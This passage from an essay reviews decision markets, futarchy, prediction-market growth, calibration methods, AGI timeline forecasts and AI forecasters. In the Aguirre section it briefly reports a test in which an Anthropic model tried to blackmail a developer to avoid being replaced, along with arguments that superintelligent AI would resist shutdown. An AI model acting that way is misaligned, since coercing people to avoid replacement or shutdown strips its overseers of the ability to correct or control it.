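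Dynomight then proposed a version without that escape, in which each day brings a one in 30 chance that the market closes and a one in 30 chance that the truth comes out. Even a much worse coin B can win under these rules. Suppose B has a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, and the market runs 200 times. In 100 runs the market closes first, and B lands heads in 45 of them. In the other 100 the truth comes out first. B turns out to be the always-heads coin in 45 of those, and bets on it are cancelled in the other 55. A bet on B therefore pays in 90 of the 145 runs where it isn't cancelled, which makes it worth 62 cents, so B beats the 60% coin.

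In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are biased. He says the bias arises when information comes out after the market sets a price but before the decision is made, and his advice is "Don't do that." If the decision date is uncertain, he would open a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. He had already listed the bias as a problem in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, before Dynomight raised it.

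His answer deals with public news that arrives late, but not with a board that keeps secrets. For that problem, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. In the chief executive example, this alone lowers the price for keeping only from 116 to about 114. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the contract should count only when the rejection was random. In this example it should, because the price would then be 84 for keeping and 89 for dismissal, which is exactly the right gap. But that contract would count in only one case in forty, and in all the others traders would get their money back without profit.

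Dynomight is right that conditional prices don't measure effects by themselves, but good design can make them do so, as Hanson says. Dynomight accepts that fixes exist but warns that they all have drawbacks.

### Futarchy

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Legislators would define national welfare instead of passing bills. They might start with GDP and add leisure, nature and international respect, each with a weight. An agency would publish the resulting number every month, and traders would buy and sell an asset that pays in proportion to it. Each bill would have two markets for the asset, one conditional on the bill passing and the other on it failing. If the price was higher in the first market, the bill would become law.

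Anyone could bid at auction for one of perhaps two slots a day to propose a bill. If the bill passed, the proposer might receive 5% of its estimated value to the nation. A bill worth $10 billion would earn its proposer $500 million, so someone who gave it a 20% chance of passing could bid up to $100 million. Greenberg asks whether this would let rich people propose all the laws. Hanson replies that they would lose their money whenever the markets rejected their bills.

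Greenberg also suspects that proposers would add clauses to good bills to benefit themselves. Hanson imagines a parks reform with a private tax attached, and says someone else would then earn a reward by proposing to drop the tax. But if a slot costs $100 million and the reward is 5%, repealing a clause is profitable only if the clause costs the nation more than $2 billion. A tax that just moves money from everyone to one person may also leave GDP almost unchanged, so market prices would show little gain from repeal unless the legislators had given weight to fairness.

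Small bills would also be hard for traders to assess. A gain of $1 billion is about 0.003% of a year's American GDP, and traders would have to detect differences of that size twice a day.

### Hypocrisy, and Greenberg's doubts

Hanson thinks futarchy's biggest weakness is that it makes hypocrisy harder. Voters like politicians who promise to protect nature or stamp out prostitution, he says, but they often don't want much to happen. If legislators gave prostitution a large negative weight in the welfare measure, the markets would lead to laws that actually reduced it, through arrests and harsh enforcement, and people might hate the result.

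Greenberg doubts that anyone would oppose futarchy in advance for this reason. Hanson clarifies that he expects people to dislike the consequences of a trial and conclude that it had gone badly, without necessarily knowing why. That is plausible for vice laws, which are often enforced half-heartedly, but no trial has come close to testing it.

Greenberg's own doubts are more ordinary: the idea is very unfamiliar, people distrust complicated financial systems, and he worries about what the worst person in the world would do with it. Hanson thinks people are uneasy mostly because they would lose the usual reassurance of seeing admired people in charge. He adds that people game the present system too, and that small trials would expose the proposal's faults.

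The comparison with the present system is fair, but experience with cryptocurrency projects supports Greenberg's concern. Some of these projects let conditional markets in their own tokens decide which proposals to adopt. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push the token's price in the "pass" market above its price in the "fail" market without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are needed. Hanson wanted an open auction partly to stop politicians from blocking good bills, and a gatekeeper would restore some of that power to block.

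### The markets in 2026

In the 2022 episode, Wildeford complained that thin markets made prices fluctuate and left too little profit for people who were right. Trading has since grown, with combined monthly volume on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, rising from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*). Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter (Gouker 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). Nearly half of that involved parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen.

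Most of this money goes into bets that give the public little useful information. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a forecasting company, estimates that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. The article examines about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges and finds only 6,797 that might help people who aren't betting. Some of these help readers interpret the news, such as markets on inflation, and the median market in that group had just $13,000 of trading by the end of 2025.

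Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The potentially useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 and haven't improved since. Asterisk couldn't compare the exchanges with Metaculus because too few of their questions matched, so we still don't know whether real money produces better forecasts.

Prediction markets have had both successes and failures on individual questions. In June 2025 they put the chance of American strikes on Iran that week at 58%, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, and the strikes happened. In 2021 Kalshi's traders put the chance that German COVID cases would pass a threshold at 3%, and cases passed it after Omicron arrived. Kalshi's weekly COVID markets averaged only $8,000 each, so even a large exchange can have very thin markets on important questions.

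Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. Hanson has long argued that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, who then correct the price. But in a large field experiment on Manifold, researchers placed trades to move prices, and the effect had faded but was still visible two months later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Manifold uses play money, which may make people slower to correct a price, but a futarchy that decided two bills a day would also have many markets with few traders.

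Insider trading has become a practical problem for prediction markets. Prosecutors charged a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). If he held the contracts until they paid out, he paid an average of about 8 cents for each. In October, Kalshi was examining small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*).

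Hanson is right that insiders make prices more accurate. But a soldier who bets on a secret operation may tip off its target, and people who lose to insiders have good reason to stop trading. His suggestion that a company's founders should choose the rule on insider trading makes sense for the company's own shares, but it doesn't help with bets on wars and government appointments, where nobody involved has agreed to let insiders profit.

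The exchanges' legal position is unsettled too. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a kind of financial derivative, and so are exempt from state gambling laws. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, supports Kalshi against most of the states. Three appeals courts have split on the question, as Vladeck (2026) explains in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. In October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the Commission sued Utah. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have asked the Supreme Court to take up New Jersey's case, according to Tupikova (2026) in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*.

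Trials of decision markets are still rare. Hanson told Greenberg in 2023 that crypto organisations had talked about them but hadn't run any. In *My Best Idea* (April 2026), he reported some trials in the last few years but still found it hard to recruit organisations. Crypto projects such as MetaDAO and Optimism have used conditional markets for decisions about funding and policy. Manifold's users let a decision market choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors and won 4–3, but picking at random would have given them an even chance of winning.

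Companies have more experience with ordinary prediction markets on deadlines and sales. Hanson says the ones that lasted covered subjects on which managers had expressed no opinion. When a market contradicted the managers and turned out to be right, they tended to shut it down. That would be a serious obstacle for decision markets, which are meant for questions on which managers have opinions.

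## Estimating what is hard to measure or far off, including AI

Prediction markets and forecasting sites work best on questions that resolve within a year or two. Many decisions depend on something vaguer, such as how beneficial a project will be, or on something that may not happen for decades. The consultant Doug Hubbard argues in Clearer Thinking's *Measuring everything that matters* (2024) that vagueness is rarely a good excuse for not measuring.

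### From a vague quantity to a range

Hubbard defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction in uncertainty based on observation". It can be inexact or indirect. A bathroom scale, for example, directly measures only how far a spring has moved. When Greenberg brings up love, Hubbard asks whether you have ever seen one couple more in love than another. If so, you saw something that made you think that, and once you can describe what you saw, you can collect data on it. He also asks why you want to know. A bank that lends to family businesses may only care whether the owners will stay married, which is a much narrower question.

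To estimate an unknown number, Hubbard tells people to start with an absurdly wide range and narrow it. If you don't know when Napoleon was born, you can start with 1000 to 2000, then narrow that because he was born after Columbus and before television. You keep going until you start to feel unsure. Then you compare two bets that each pay $1,000. You win the first if the answer is inside your range, and you have a 90% chance of winning the second by spinning a dial. If you would rather spin the dial, you aren't 90% sure of your range and should widen it. Hubbard also has people assume that their answer is wrong and explain why. He says arguing for the answer doesn't help because people already favour it.

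He says about 80% of his trainees finish statistically indistinguishable from a perfectly calibrated person. That is easy to achieve on a short test. With ten 90% ranges, a calibrated person will get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score of seven would pass. Someone whose ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time would get seven or more right 78% of the time. Still, Kelly and Mandel tested his course independently and also found that people gave much better ranges afterwards.

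You can learn a lot from a very small random sample. If you ask five randomly chosen employees how long they spend on a weekly report, there is a 93.75% chance that the median for the whole company lies between the lowest and highest answers. The range misses the median only if the five answers are all above it or all below it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Hubbard calls this the Rule of Five, and it works for a company of any size. But it requires a random sample, so it can't be used for things that haven't happened yet.

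Hubbard doesn't think people should measure everything. Information is worth paying for only if it might prevent a costly mistake, so he estimates its maximum value by multiplying the probability of the mistake by the loss it would cause. If a restaurant has a 70% chance of making its buyer $150,000 and a 30% chance of losing $200,000, buying it is worth $45,000 on average. Perfect information would save the buyer $200,000 in 30% of cases, so it is worth up to $60,000. Hubbard finds that companies tend to measure the wrong things. They estimate the cost of a software project in detail when the benefits are more uncertain, and they leave out the chance of cancellation.

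### Intuition against calculation

Hubbard's evidence against gut feeling is good, but he overstates it. He says the psychologist Paul Meehl collected well over 150 comparisons of experts with statistical models and found only about six in which the experts did as well or slightly better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies. The models did clearly better in a third to a half of them, the experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were near ties. Experts therefore kept up with the models far more often than Hubbard suggests, although a tie still favours the model if it is cheaper.

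He also credits Tetlock's finding about the 284 experts to the Good Judgment Project, though it comes from the earlier *Expert Political Judgment*.

Hubbard says a formula that predicts an expert's judgements tends to forecast better than the expert does. To build one, you give the expert many cases, record the judgements and fit the formula to them. The formula is fitted without data on outcomes and reproduces the expert's biases. Hubbard explains its advantage by saying that about 20% of the variation in experts' judgements is personal inconsistency, whereas the formula always gives the same answer to the same case.

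The gain is small. If 20% of the variance in judgements is noise, removing it should raise their correlation with outcomes by about 12%. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a gain very close to that for clinicians who tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and formulas that imitated them reached 0.31. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so the clinicians lost more accuracy by not knowing which signs mattered than by being inconsistent.

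### Several simple models

Combining several people's estimates also reduces error. Hubbard gives the example of three experts who independently put a claim at 70%, when about half of such claims are true. He says the combined probability is about 81%. If the experts really are independent, it should be about 93%, because each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, which takes even odds to 343 to 27. A figure of 81% would make sense if the experts shared much of their information, as experts normally do.

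Wildeford faces the same problem at Rethink Priorities, which advises donors on questions with little data. He tells Greenberg that he used to build one complex model and trust it completely. He now prefers a few simple models that everyone can understand and criticise. Several people then weigh and debate the results and settle on a judgement that they still somewhat doubt.

He learned this partly from an embarrassing mistake. He had misplaced a parenthesis in a complex model, and correcting it made the final answer seven times larger.

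In what he calls the "many models project", he has also asked several people to model the same quantity separately and give 90% intervals. In one case, they estimated the value of a dollar spent lobbying for tobacco taxes in poorer countries. Their answers varied greatly with their assumptions about the cost of lobbying, its chance of success and how smokers respond to taxes.

Moderate differences in assumptions can produce a large gap between estimates. In an invented example, one modeller thinks a campaign costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of gaining 50,000 years of healthy life, which comes to $100 per expected year. Another thinks it costs $3 million and has a 5% chance of gaining 20,000 years, which comes to $3,000. Each assumption differs by at most a factor of four, but the estimates differ by a factor of thirty.

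Wildeford therefore reads a model's 90% interval as a 70% or 80% interval. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the interval runs from 20 to 80. A true 90% interval would then run from about 12 to 88 if the original was really an 80% interval, and from about 2 to 98 if it was really a 70% interval. Similarly, he doubles the standard error of polls. A two-point lead with a standard error of two points normally implies an 84% chance of being ahead, and doubling the error lowers that to 69%. His adjustment for models is only a rule of thumb, but the one for polls has good support. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) found that actual errors were about twice as large as the stated margins implied.

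Greenberg says he is more sceptical of big numerical models than Wildeford. Partway through a long analysis, he will find a choice he doubts and have no way to work out how a different choice would have changed the answer. These models involve too many choices that a reader might reject. If a model depends on twenty independent choices and you have a 95% chance of accepting each, you have only a 36% chance of accepting them all. He also worries about bugs. His team once spent two months struggling with a published software package before finding that one line of code made its answers completely wrong.

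Wildeford mostly agrees, but replies that a model should be small and open enough for a reader to change a 14 to a 9 and see how the result changes. He once published a political poll with all its raw data and sliders for the main assumptions. This answers Greenberg when the doubtful choice is a number, but not when the model leaves out something important. You have a better chance of noticing the omission if other people build their own models from scratch.

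### Putting a date on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can. Forecasting when it will arrive is harder than forecasting an election, even setting aside uncertainty about the technology.

With two candidates and no information, you can start at 50% each. Greenberg points out that a date has no such default. If you divide the future into periods and give each an equal probability, the answer depends on how you divide it. With the periods 2027–2030, 2031–2040 and "later", equal probabilities give a 67% chance that the event happens before 2041. Splitting "later" into three periods lowers that to 40%.

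Wildeford adds that the last period has no end, and that how much probability to put there is an unsolved question. The choice can move the headline date by decades. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2058.

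The table keeps the experts' dates for AGI before 2100 and changes only the share given to "later". Its figures are based on the assumption that the probability is spread evenly between the published points.

| Chance given to "after 2100 or never" | Year when AGI becomes as likely as not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2050 |
| 10% | 2053 |
| 20% (the experts' figure) | 2058 |
| 33% | 2065 |
| 40% | 2077 |
| 50% | 2100 |

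People also disagree about what would count as AGI. The institute's panel required a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when a majority of panellists would agree that such a system exists. An earlier tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. Two people with the same expectations about the technology could reasonably give very different dates for these events.

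Forecasters also tend to revise their AGI dates in the same direction at the same time. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, the writer Benjamin Todd was the only tracked forecaster who moved his date earlier in 2025. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should revise it now.

### Aguirre on predictions, decisions and AI risk

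Anthony Aguirre co-founded Metaculus, which has collected forecasts on AI for about a decade. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he calls it the gold standard among forecasting platforms and "a little bit of a Wikipedia of the future". He claims that almost nobody will find better AI forecasts elsewhere, though he doesn't claim to know how accurate they will be. He says people can test this by forecasting on the site and comparing their results with the crowd's, which he expects to be better. That is a fair test for an individual, but it can't show that Metaculus beats a market or another good crowd.

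A decision requires a goal, some options and a prediction of which option serves the goal best. Aguirre thinks prediction alone does "a surprisingly small part of the job". Metaculus helps people make predictions, but nothing comparable helps them work out their goals and which predictions they need. They also often need many narrow predictions quickly, and the questions on the site rarely match theirs exactly. Aguirre expects AI systems to fix this second problem by answering any well-posed question at once, about as accurately as Metaculus does.

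In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says policymakers can't easily defend a decision by pointing to a number from a group of people recruited online. They can more easily defend one by citing analysts who explain what is driving the risk.

Aguirre spends most of his episode arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is dangerous. He says people could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than its overseers would wait ages for each instruction, and almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. He supports this with test results, such as an Anthropic model that tried to blackmail a developer to avoid replacement. But he gives no date or probability for losing control.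 He calls the chance that uncontrollable AIs settle on ethics compatible with human well-being "relatively low" but not "super low", which is the kind of phrase forecasters complain about. Later, when Greenberg asks about simulating a brain, Aguirre readily offers 70%, 30% and "a couple of percent".

An argument can be right without a number, and researchers can test each new model to see whether bad behaviour grows with capability, as he claims. But if he gave a number, readers could see how far his view is from those of people who disagree, and which evidence should change it.

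Forecasting might not settle the disagreement over AI risk soon. Karger describes a study of 22 people in which half put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other half put it at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best question would be expected to close about one percentage point of the gap. Both sides gave roughly 90% to AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They put the risk of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 40% and 30%, so much of the dispute was about timing.

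### How forecasts of AI have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. These four misses aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all four results.

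Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

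These results partly support both Hubbard and Wildeford. Individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula. There is less support for Wildeford's hope of using track records when the risks are distant. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the dangers facing humanity by 2100, so we can't yet use it to decide which side to believe.

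AI was still progressing faster than forecasters expected in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Half of all outcomes should exceed a well-judged median, but a model shouldn't come this close to an eight-month forecast within three weeks.

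The panel has also raised its forecasts of AI's effect on society. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI by more than the experts in the 2022 tournament, were now roughly where the experts had been nine months earlier. Nobody can score either forecast until 2040, so the change shows only that both groups came to think their earlier numbers were too low.

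Wildeford came 14th of 421 in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The questions covered technical progress and real-world effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. His rank suggests that a good general forecaster who follows AI closely can forecast it well too. But we can't judge from his rank how close his numbers were, since everyone in a contest can guess too low.

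### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete at forecasting against people who failed to foresee those systems. The results depend heavily on whether the questions were still unresolved when the AI answered.

Testing an AI forecaster on past questions is quick, but the AI may have learned the outcomes in training, or its web search may turn up articles written afterwards. On questions that had already resolved, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found that a small share of its search results leaked later information. They also ran it live on 64 market questions, too few to tell whether it was more or less accurate than the market price.

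The best humans have stayed ahead for longer in live tests. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* came out in October 2025, the best model on its benchmark scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). A reader objected that this compared a single model with the median of a group. Using the median does give the group a real advantage, given how much it helped in the 2022 tournament. But Metaculus also compared teams with teams, and its professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

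By the summer of 2026, the gap between the best bots and the best human forecasters had almost closed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in the spring Metaculus Cup, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and the same bot was around 40th partway through the summer round. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concludes that the best bots and the best people are too close to tell apart, though bots may be slightly ahead in finance and humans may be slightly ahead elsewhere.

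Preseen's AI also turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This profit is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that no human would have time to find. Preseen's founder doesn't expect to repeat it because the easy profits are gone.

Aguirre's prediction about instant answers has largely come true. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. They could all be wrong, but people can now get a professional-looking estimate for an ordinary decision quickly and cheaply.

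Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the best results will come from superforecasters working with AI. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the human standard isn't fixed, because professionals use AI too.

How far AI can surpass the best human forecasters depends on how predictable the future is. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think trained humans are already near the limit on geopolitical events. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. He makes three rough estimates of the ceiling, based on past advances in forecasting and chess, and all three imply gains that are useful but far short of foresight. If a market of very good forecasters gave 50%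 to an event that then happened, an ideal AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the estimate.

Nobody has tested these systems much on questions that take decades to resolve. Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided the question was outside what they were good at. He may be right, since superforecasters have a poor record on AI, but he admits he rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his own views.
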